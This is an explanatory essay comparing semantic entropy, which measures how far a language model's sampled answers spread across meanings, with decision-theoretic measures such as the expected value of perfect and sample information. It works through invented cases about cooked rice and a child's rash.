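# Should uncertainty in AI answers be measured over meanings or over the decisions they lead to?

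## Which differences among a model's answers count

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Sometimes only the phrasing differs, and sometimes the substance does. Researchers in uncertainty quantification, the field that quantifies how far to trust a prediction, ask the question many times and measure how much the answers vary. A hospital or a company can use that measurement to pick out the answers that a person should check before anyone acts on them.

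Researchers disagree about which differences among a model's answers count. Some count distinct meanings, while others consider whether the differences would change what the user should do and how bad a wrong choice would be.

### Why the answers vary

A model composes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula:

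$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of token is. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the choice is between two tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. The same scores give about 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2. Each token depends on all those before it, so one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

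Ordinary users get this randomness without asking for it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash both have a default temperature of 1.0 (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*), and most public chat services use the same setting.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but a little variation remains in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to the load on the server. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which may be enough to change which of two closely scored tokens comes out ahead.

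When a model reasons before it answers, chance can affect the reasoning as well as the answer. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) treats each call to the model as randomly drawing a line of reasoning, then drawing an answer with probabilities that depend on that reasoning.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, separate random drawing from two other causes of variation, ambiguity in the question and gaps in what the model learned in training. In one example of the effect of random drawing, they asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, who voiced Gomez in the television cartoons based on *The Addams Family*. The model always gave the correct answer, John Astin, when it chose the most probable token at every step, but sometimes gave Ted Cassidy when it drew tokens at random. A consistent answer can still be wrong, as when the same model was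 asked for Walter Matthau's first film and named the same wrong title every time.

### From answers to probabilities

Sampled answers are a model's answers to one question, drawn repeatedly with the randomness left on. The simplest way to turn them into probabilities is to count them. If 19 of 20 sampled answers name a virus and one names a bacterium, the estimates are 95% and 5%. Small samples make these estimates rough, especially for rare answers. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from a set of ten draws about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

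If the developer discloses the token probabilities, a researcher can read them directly instead of counting answers over repeated runs. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares the two methods using a question about which brand of nappies to buy. Counting records only the brand each run names, while the probabilities at the point where the brand name is due give the chance of every brand, including those the run did not pick.

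A free-form answer may have no single point of this kind. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer to get the probability of the whole, then adds the probabilities of answers that share a meaning. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The two Paris answers have a total probability of 0.9 and form one meaning class, a group of sampled answers that mean the same thing in different words.

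Adding answers together in this way requires a prior decision about which differences to ignore.

### Wording, meaning and action

Someone with two-day-old cooked rice in the fridge asks a model how long cooked rice keeps. "Up to four days" and "It will keep for as long as four days" differ only in wording. "Three days" and "four days" differ in meaning, since they cannot both be the limit, but this person can eat the rice either way. "One day" changes the action, because the person would then throw the rice out.

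Whether a difference between answers changes what a person does depends on the person's situation as well as on the answers. If the rice had been in the fridge for three and a half days, "three days" would have meant throwing it out and "four days" would have meant it was still fine to eat.

The three levels have a precedent in Warren Weaver's *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), which divides communication into a technical problem (how accurately the symbols arrive), a semantic problem (how precisely they convey the intended meaning) and an effectiveness problem (how far the meaning affects conduct in the desired way). *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) builds a formal theory on that division. It treats different meanings that lead to the same best action as equivalent and uses pragmatic entropy to measure the spread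 that remains.

It is harder to establish how often real answers differ at each level than the rice example suggests. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patient-written questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, asking each one three times through every access route they compared. They then measured the overlap between repeat answers, meaning the number of items two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 17% to 18% for the web pages that GPT-5.4 cited, 59% to 66% for clinical concepts such as diagnoses, tests and treatments, and 69% to 75% for levels of care, which ranged from self-care to calling 911.

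These figures suggest that the answers vary a great deal in their sources and much less in their advice, but the last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used only five levels of care, and a typical GPT-5.4 answer named about four of them. Two answers that each picked four of the five at random would overlap by 68% on average. An answer may also name a level without recommending it, for example by mentioning the emergency department only to advise against going.

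Medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, shows differences in action more clearly, because the model's output is a judgement about how soon the patient needs care. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system built on a language model and compares it with simpler setups on 50 scenarios. A model with web search changed its triage prediction between repeated runs in 13 of the 50 scenarios. The purpose-built system matched the reference level of urgency on all ten runs in 47 of them. The recommended action can therefore change between runs, but this depends heavily on how developers set the model up.

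Dalla Pria and colleagues found much steadier behaviour at the level of meaning. They put 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 30 times each, and also tried five reframings of every question. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares the lists. Two long answers on one topic can probably score as very similar even if one sentence in one of them reverses the advice, so the high scores don't show how often the recommended action changed.

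### Entropy, and two cases of a child's rash

The standard measure of spread is entropy, which Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories brought into communication theory in 1948. For a set of options with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ it is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four has 2 bits and a choice among sixteen has 4. As Weaver explained, entropy is highest when the options are equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain. Applying the formula to the probabilities of meaning classes gives semantic entropy.

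Suppose a parent describes a child's rash to a model and collects a sample of its answers. In case A, the answers name four mild infections equally often, and home care is best for all of them. In case B, nearly all the answers name a mild virus, but a few name meningitis, a dangerous infection that needs immediate hospital treatment. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy and have no medical basis.

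| Case | Meaning class | Probability | Contribution to entropy (bits) | Best action if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Roseola | 25% | 0.50 | Care at home |
| A | Fifth disease | 25% | 0.50 | Care at home |
| A | Hand, foot and mouth disease | 25% | 0.50 | Care at home |
| A | Mild chickenpox | 25% | 0.50 | Care at home |
| B | Mild virus | 95% | 0.07 | Care at home |
| B | Meningitis | 5% | 0.22 | Hospital at once |

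In case A, each answer contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, because the base-2 logarithm of one quarter is −2. The total is 2 bits. In case B, the virus contributes 0.95 × 0.074 bits and meningitis 0.05 × 4.32 bits, for a total of 0.29 bits. By this measure, the answers in case A are about seven times as uncertain as those in case B.

The formula contains only probabilities, so the entropy would stay at 0.29 bits if meningitis in case B were replaced with a second harmless virus. Weaver illustrated the point with a choice between two messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". If the two are equally likely, the choice amounts to one bit, even though one message contains far more than the other.

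### What the parent stands to lose

Accounting for consequences requires three terms from decision theory, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) applies to machine learning. The state is the fact that the user does not know and on which the best choice depends. For the parent, it is the child's actual illness. An action is something the user can do, such as staying at home or going to hospital. The loss is a number for how bad an action is in a given state.

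Since the user does not know the state, the loss of an action is also unknown at the moment of choosing. What the user can work out is the expected loss, the average over all the states, with each state weighted by its probability:

$$\text{expected loss of action } a=\sum_{z} p(z)\,\ell(a,z)$$

where $z$ runs over the states, $p(z)$ is the probability of a state and $\ell(a,z)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ in it. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

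Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rice has spoiled. Throwing it away wastes a portion of food, a loss of 1, whether or not it has spoiled. Eating it causes no loss if it is sound and food poisoning, a loss of 30, if it has spoiled. The expected loss of eating it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3, so throwing it away is the best action, even though the rice is probably fine.

An action that is best in this sense can still be a bad one. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the calculation uses the decision-maker's own probabilities, which may not match reality, and they acknowledge that it can be hard to know what the losses should be. The parent also has to assume that how often the model names an illness, as shown in the table, is the chance that the child has it, which may be false.

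We can grant the assumption for now. In case A, the parent doesn't know which of four illnesses the child has, but doesn't need to, because care at home is right for all four. In case B, a parent who goes with the likelier answer and stays at home will be wrong one time in twenty, and the child may then die. Case A looks more uncertain, but case B is the one in which the parent may choose wrongly. Which case should a measure of uncertainty rank higher?

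Under the method of Kuhn and colleagues, case A is more uncertain because its answers spread over more meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) develops this method further. A wide spread is a sign that the model may be producing arbitrary and incorrect answers, whatever the user plans to do with them.

Bickford Smith and colleagues start from decisions, as does *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026). On this approach the answer is case B, because there the unknown state affects what the parent should do and a mistake would have serious consequences. A further question or check is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent, which decision theorists call the value of information, outweighs the burden of asking.

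## The case for measuring over meanings

Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to spot answers that are likely to be wrong when nobody has the right answer to check against, not to help a parent decide whether to go to hospital.

### The calculation

Farquhar and colleagues first sample ten answers per question at a temperature of 1, leaving out the least probable tokens at each step. They sample one more at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to the model's most probable answer, and check that one for correctness.

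The next step is to sort the ten answers into meaning classes. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts either one must accept the other. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein involved in cell growth. "It targets KRAS G12C" entails "It targets a mutant KRAS protein", but the second answer doesn't entail the first because it doesn't specify which mutation, so the two go into different classes.

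The test has to take the question into account. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris", but on its own it is not a statement and entails nothing.

A second model usually does the testing. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters. Ten answers make 45 pairs and up to 90 tests, but the program can skip most of them by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing class. If none matches, it starts a new class. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

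The last step is to add up the probabilities within each class and take the entropy of the totals:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log_2 P(c\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s$ is an answer, $s_i$ is its $i$-th token, $s_{<i}$ are the tokens before it, and $c$ is a meaning class. The original papers use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. In the example of the French capital, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have an entropy of 1.36 bits if each counts separately. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.47 bits. If the second answer had been "Rome", no two answers would have shared a meaning, and the entropy would have stayed at 1.36 bits.

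Two complications arise in practice. Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the sum covers only the answers in the sample. Long answers also have tiny probabilities, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore score each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, although they acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification. With scores of this kind the class totals can add up to more than 1, so they divide each total by the sum of them all:

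$$\hat P(C_i)=\frac{p(C_i)}{\sum_j p(C_j)}$$

Many developers do not disclose token probabilities. A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, can be used without them because it only counts answers. If $n_i$ of the $M$ sampled answers fall into class $C_i$, the estimated probability of that class is $n_i/M$.

Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times, each time in different words. It names KRAS G12C in six answers, KRAS G12D in three, and EGFR, a different protein, in one. The table shows both versions of the calculation, using invented numbers. Each answer's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, found by averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result.

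| Meaning class | Answers | Share by counting | Score of each answer | Total score | Share by token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 60% | 0.8 | 4.8 | 80% |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 15% |
| EGFR | 1 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5% |
| **Semantic entropy** | | **1.30 bits** | | | **0.88 bits** |

Without grouping, ten different wordings would count as ten different answers and give an entropy of 3.32 bits. The two versions of semantic entropy differ here because the G12C answers get more weight from their token probabilities than from their count. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well over whole sets of questions.

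### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

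The experiments used models with up to 30 billion parameters from OPT, a family of open models from Meta, and about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The model had to answer TriviaQA's trivia questions from memory, but it could read the passage that each CoQA question was about. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It did better than the entropy of the wordings, a measure of word overlap between the answers, and P(True), which is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true.

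Much of the signal comes from the number of classes of meaning. On TriviaQA, ten answers fell into 3.9 classes on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the classes, without computing entropy, gave an AUROC of 0.79. The same count gave only 0.66 on CoQA, so the probabilities contributed more on that dataset.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in 2024. They took six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the source passages, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the results were:

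| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Unlike semantic entropy, the trained classifier had to learn from questions with known answers, and it did worse when the new questions came from a different dataset.

Longer texts need more preparation before semantic entropy can be measured. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. Regenerating a sentence did not help, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. So they had a model write questions that each claim would answer, asked GPT-4 those questions afresh, and averaged the semantic entropy of the replies. This detected false claims better than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4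 whether a claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only once the system had rejected the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. A model that sometimes names KRAS G12C and sometimes KRAS G12D is confabulating when it names the wrong one. Repeating a common misconception every time does not count as confabulation, and Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. The experiments nevertheless counted errors of every kind, so the figure of 0.79 probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, though it is the relevant figure for a user who wants to avoid errors whatever their cause.

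### Later comparisons

Researchers have since tested semantic entropy on newer models and against newer methods, with mixed results. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of questions. It was among the best methods on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, where a correct answer can take many forms. On TruthfulQA, which offered fixed options, it did worse than asking the model in a second message how confident it was. Asking also worked better on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that were very hard for models of the time, and discarding the SimpleQA answers with the highest discrete semantic entropy did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

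Results were more favourable with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In tests included in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), semantic entropy was noticeably better than the model's stated confidence for choosing which questions to answer. However, across all the models in the review, no family of methods was best at both ranking answers and calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often answers are correct.

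Some newer methods still group answers by meaning but change the later steps. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the probabilities with the raw scores from which the model computes them. In tests with two models and two sets of questions, one in Chinese and one in English, this raised the AUROC by 2.8 to 5.9 percentage points. The raw scores help particularly when all the sampled answers agree, because semantic entropy is then zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines semantic entropy with a classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct. The classifier needs labelled examples, which Farquhar and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

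*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) orders methods by the stage of the model's computation at which they measure uncertainty. The internal states come first, then the token probabilities, then the meaning of the answer. Each step discards information, which would explain why other signals can add something to a measure over meanings. Meanings are easier for a person to interpret, but the measure is only as reliable as the procedure that decides which answers mean the same.

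### Examination questions in women's health

Medicine is the obvious place to try the method, since a fluent wrong answer can do serious harm. Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), using questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so they were unlikely to be in the model's training data. The researchers changed them from multiple-choice to short-answer questions and sampled ten answers to each. The journal version, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, covers 1,670 questions.

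They compared semantic entropy with perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable an answer's tokens were on average. A language model marked GPT-4o's answers and judged about half of them correct. Against those marks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 and perplexity 0.62. Three specialists then marked the answers to a random subset of 105 questions. Against their marks, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97, while perplexity's was 0.57, little better than guessing. When all ten answers to a question fell into one class, the specialists judged that class correct 90% of the time. With two classes, the larger one was correct only 11% of the time, and with three or more it was almost never correct.

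Penny-Dimri and colleagues infer that the automatic marking had hidden how well semantic entropy works. That may be so, but the comparison with perplexity is imperfect because the two figures refer to different answers. Semantic entropy was judged on the largest class of answers, and perplexity on the single answer with the lowest perplexity. The study's automatic scoring also treated a tie for the largest class as an error, and ties occur only when the answers are spread out. If the specialists' results followed the same rule, it would have favoured semantic entropy.

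For questions with a single class, the specialists judged the class correct 90% of the time but the lowest-perplexity answer correct only 57% of the time, which is odd because that answer presumably belonged to the class. Either they marked the two by different standards, or some of the classes contained answers with different meanings.

Perplexity is a weak baseline. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, a study of medical licensing examinations, it did worse than the probability of the answer token with every model. With Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity scored 0.77 and the token probability scored 0.84. The women's health study gives good evidence that, in a specialised field, answers are more often wrong when they vary more in meaning, but weaker evidence that semantic entropy is the best way to detect errors.

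The specialists also checked the grouping and found it fully successful for only 30% of the questions. To be fully successful, a grouping had to put all answers with the same meaning in one class and answers with different meanings in different classes, so a single misplaced answer made it fail.

This low figure could occur even with a fairly accurate test of entailment. Kuhn and colleagues found that their classifier agreed with hand labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. To group ten answers that all mean the same thing, the program must get all nine comparisons right. If each comparison has a 92.7% chance of being right and errors are independent, it would succeed about half the time. Answers that fall into several classes need more comparisons, and medical answers are probably harder to compare than trivia.

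*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) explains that splitting paraphrases into separate classes makes the model look too uncertain, while merging different meanings makes it look too certain. To address these errors, the paper replaces the entailment test with grouping by distance between numerical representations of the answers' content, and rejects any grouping that contains a class whose answers are too far apart.

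Semantic entropy can rank questions usefully even when the grouping fails on most of them and the individual scores are wrong. One misplaced answer seldom changes a score enough to put a question whose answers all mean the same thing above one whose answers have five meanings, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A hospital that wants to review the most doubtful tenth of its answers needs only the ranking, but if it treats a score of 0.9 bits as a definite amount of uncertainty, it relies on the grouping being right.

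### Why meanings and not decisions

The experiments show that spread in meaning is a usable sign of error. The further claim that uncertainty should be measured over meanings even when someone will act on the answer rests mainly on what measuring it over decisions would require.

Measuring uncertainty over decisions requires knowing what the decision is, and a chatbot usually lacks that information. The question about cooked rice might come from someone with a portion in the fridge or from someone writing a leaflet for a school kitchen. The leaflet will reach people unknown to both its writer and the chatbot. Semantic entropy depends only on the question and the model, so the same figure is valid for all of these people.

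Measuring uncertainty over decisions also requires someone to assign a loss to each outcome. For the child's rash, this means putting one number on a child's death and another on a needless night in hospital. Parents, doctors and insurers would choose different numbers, and it is not obvious that the company running the chatbot should choose for them. If the company reports only how much the answers differ in meaning, the people affected can apply their own values.

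A measure of meaning can also be checked against the facts. The examinations in women's health have an answer key, and where the automatic marking was doubtful, specialists could mark the answers again. But an answer key can't show that the loss from food poisoning should have been 50 instead of 30. If a measure built on losses sends the wrong answers to a reviewer, it may be hard to tell whether the probabilities or the losses were wrong.

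These are strong arguments for keeping facts and values apart, but they support the list of meaning classes more than the entropy. A parent can apply their values to "mild virus, 95%; meningitis, 5%", but not to the entropy of those answers, 0.29 bits, because they can't tell from it that the rare answer is meningitis. The list is useful to every reader, while the entropy is useful mainly to those who want to know how likely the model is to be wrong.

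### Certain of the answer, free in the reasons

Responses can differ in meaning and still give the same answer, though the case so far assumes otherwise. Wang and Holmes (2024) give an example in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*. A model is certain of the answer to a question and has many supporting facts to draw on, any one of which would be enough. Each time, it gives the same answer but picks different facts.

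Suppose the question is whether the Earth is round, and ten sampled answers are all yes, each with a different reason. The reasons include the curved shadow on the Moon during a lunar eclipse, ships that disappear hull first, and photographs from space. None of these answers entails any other, since someone could accept the point about the shadow without having heard of the ships. The entailment test therefore puts each answer in its own class, and semantic entropy is 3.32 bits, which is the maximum for ten answers and the same score that ten contradictory guesses would get.

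A looser test of sameness does not fully solve the problem. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, a plain "yes" matches both "yes, because of the shadow" and "yes, because of the ships", but the two longer answers do not match each other. If the plain "yes" comes first in the sample, all the others go into its class, but if it comes last, there may be nine classes. Wang and Holmes point out that a trained model's entailment judgements may not be consistent enough to define classes at all.

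Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that answers should be grouped by what they say in response to the question, ignoring the rest. All ten answers then fall into one class, and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues partly did this in the original experiments. They told the models to answer in a single brief sentence, which leaves little room for supporting facts, and for biographies they replaced free text with specific questions that had short answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, explicitly instructs the grouping model to put answers together if they share a core clinical idea, such as the same diagnosis, treatment or management plan, even if the explanations differ.

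The reply works for the Earth, but it implies that entailment alone does not settle which differences count. Someone has to decide which part of a text is the answer, and that depends on what the question is for. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem with a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate classes and flagged a confabulation, although the model had not contradicted itself. They observe that the exact day probably does not matter here but would in another context. For example, a lawyer working out whether a deadline had passed would need it.

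*Calibrated?* acknowledges that such grouping is "inherently underdetermined", since several reasonable groupings may exist at different levels of detail, but argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. That may be enough for ranking a large set of questions, but the choice of grouping can completely change the result for a particular question. In case A of the child's rash, grouping by diagnosis gives 2 bits, while grouping by management plan gives zero because all the answers amount to care at home. The instructions in *Calibrated?* mention both diagnosis and management plan, so they permit either result.

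Grouping answers by management plan already groups them by action. Liang and colleagues allow for this by tying their definition of meaning to the purpose of the task. For them, meaning is the answer if the task is to answer a question, and the chosen action if the task is to make a decision. Even Kuhn and colleagues' original argument appeals to decisions, since it justifies ignoring differences in wording by saying that they usually do not matter in decision problems that rely on generated text. The same reasoning would justify ignoring differences in meaning that do not matter to the decision.

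One can make this reply without conceding that the stakes belong in the measure. In case B, grouping by action still leaves two classes, with probabilities of 95% and 5%. The entropy is therefore 0.29 bits, whatever the parent stands to lose by staying at home.

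## The case for measuring over decisions

Before choosing, the parent in case B could get more information, such as a test or a second opinion. Decision theorists value that information by how much it would improve the choice, on average. That improvement can also serve as a measure of uncertainty.

The method dates from the 1960s. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) set out to apply the theory of utility and personal probability to the economics of sampling, where someone must decide how much data to pay for before acting. Ronald Howard extended the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a company bidding for a building contract. The lowest bid wins, so a higher bid earns more if it succeeds but is less likely to succeed. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal the lowest rival bid. The company would then bid just below it, or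 stay out if that price did not cover its costs. The most it should pay the clairvoyant is the difference between its expected profit with the information and without it.

Howard offered this as an alternative to Shannon's theory, which leaves consequences out.

### Perfect information

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the amount by which expected loss would fall if the decision-maker learned the state before choosing. The MUCM toolkit's *Decision-based Sensitivity Analysis*, part of an online guide to uncertainty in computer simulations, gives the definition in terms of losses. In the notation used for the parent's decision, it is

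$$\text{EVPI}=\min_a\sum_z p(z)\,\ell(a,z)\;-\;\sum_z p(z)\,\min_a \ell(a,z)$$

The first term is the Bayes risk, the expected loss of the best single action under the current probabilities. The second term is the expected loss if the decision-maker learns the state first and then picks the best action for it.

The calculation needs a loss for each action in each state. These are invented, like the probabilities:

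| Action | Loss if the illness is mild | Loss if it is meningitis |
|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 0 | 1000 |
| Doctor now | 10 | 100 |

The 10 stands for the trouble of an unnecessary visit. The 100 stands for meningitis when a doctor sees the child at once and sends them to hospital, which is still serious but far less bad than if the parent stays at home. The MUCM toolkit also requires a scale on which a sure loss of 1 is exactly as bad as an even chance of losing 0 or 2. The formula makes no separate allowance for caution, so parents who would do a great deal to avoid the worst outcome must give it a larger number.

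In case A, all four possible illnesses are mild. Care at home has an expected loss of 0 and seeing a doctor has an expected loss of 10, so care at home is the better choice. Learning which illness the child has would leave the loss at 0, so the EVPI is 0, although the entropy is 2 bits.

In case B, the probability of meningitis is 5%:

- Care at home: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1000 = 50
- Doctor now: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5
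- With perfect information: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5

The best action is to see a doctor, and the EVPI is 14.5 − 5 = 9.5. This is in the same units as the loss table, so a test that settled the matter would be worth almost as much trouble as an unnecessary visit to the doctor.

The value is low, even though a child's life is at risk, because the parent already avoids the worst outcome by going to the doctor. Perfect information would only spare them the visit in the 95% of cases where the illness is mild, so its value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. A parent who followed the model's most common answer and stayed at home would have an expected loss of 50, and perfect information would reduce it by 45. EVPI assumes that people already take the best action, so it understates the benefit of a check for someone who would trust the most common answer.

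### Imperfect information

Real tests and second opinions make mistakes. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) allows for this:

$$\text{EVSI}=\min_a\sum_z p(z)\,\ell(a,z)\;-\;\sum_y p(y)\,\min_a\sum_z p(z\mid y)\,\ell(a,z)$$

Here $y$ is a possible result of the test, $p(y)$ is its probability, and $p(z\mid y)$ is the probability of state $z$ given that result. The decision-maker picks the best action after each result, and the formula averages over the results.

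Suppose a quick test gives the right result 90% of the time, both for children with meningitis and for children with a mild illness. Of 1,000 children in case B, 50 have meningitis, and the test detects 45 of them. It also gives a false alarm for 95 of the 950 with a mild illness. After a positive result, the probability of meningitis is 45 in 140, or 32%, and the parent should see a doctor. After a negative result, it is 5 in 860, or 0.6%, and staying at home has the lower expected loss, at 5.8 against 10.5 for seeing a doctor.

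The losses for the 1,000 children are 5 × 1000 for the missed cases, 45 × 100 for the detected ones and 95 × 10 for the false alarms. The total is 10,450, or 10.45 per child. Without the test, the expected loss is 14.5 per child, so the EVSI is 4.05.

Lecture notes from Linköping University also define a value for each single result. Given that result, it is the expected loss of the action that seemed best beforehand minus the expected loss of the action that seems best now. A positive meningitis test is worth nothing to the parent, because they were going to see the doctor anyway. A negative result is worth about 4.7 and occurs 86% of the time, which accounts for the test's entire value of 4.05.

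The negative results spare 855 families an unnecessary visit, which reduces the total loss by 8,550, but they also keep five children with meningitis at home who would otherwise have seen a doctor. Each of those five cases adds 900 to the loss, or 4,500 in all. The net reduction of 4,050 depends on setting the loss from untreated meningitis at 1,000, which many parents would find too low. If that loss were above 1,810, the parent should see a doctor whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing, although the EVPI would still be 9.5.

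The value of the test also depends on its accuracy:

| Accuracy of the test in each state | Expected loss | EVSI | Expected fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14.5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 10.45 | 4.05 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 7.725 | 6.775 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 5.545 | 8.955 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 5 | 9.5 | 0.29 |

A test with 80% accuracy would remove about a fifth of the entropy, on average, but would be useless to this parent, because even after a negative result the probability of meningitis would be 1.3%, high enough to justify seeing a doctor. A test is useful here only if its accuracy exceeds about 83%.

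### Why free information never has a negative value

The University of Illinois course notes *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* list three properties that follow from the formulas for the value of information: information has no value if it never changes the decision, its value is never negative, and imperfect information is never worth more than perfect information.

EVSI cannot be negative. The probabilities after each possible test result must average out to the probability before the test. In the example, the probability of meningitis rises to 32% in 14% of cases and falls to 0.6% in the other 86%, which averages 5%. A parent who ignored the result and always saw a doctor would therefore have the same expected loss as before, 14.5. A parent who uses the result can still see a doctor every time, and does something else only when that has a lower expected loss, so on average they cannot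 do worse.

EVSI cannot exceed EVPI, because one action still has to serve for every state that remains possible after an imperfect result. In each of those states, its loss is at least as high as the loss of the best action for that state. Averaging over the states and the results gives

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\min_a\sum_z p(z\mid y)\,\ell(a,z)\;\ge\;\sum_z p(z)\,\min_a \ell(a,z)$$

so the expected loss with a test is never lower than the expected loss with perfect information.

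To see when EVPI is zero, write $a^*$ for the action that is best under the current probabilities. The formula then becomes

$$\text{EVPI}=\sum_z p(z)\left[\ell(a^*,z)-\min_a \ell(a,z)\right]$$

The bracket is the extra loss from taking $a^*$ when another action would have been better in that state. It cannot be negative, so the sum is zero only if $a^*$ is a best action in every state with some chance of being true. This holds in case A, and would still hold with forty mild illnesses instead of four. Since EVSI lies between zero and EVPI, no test has any value in case A either.

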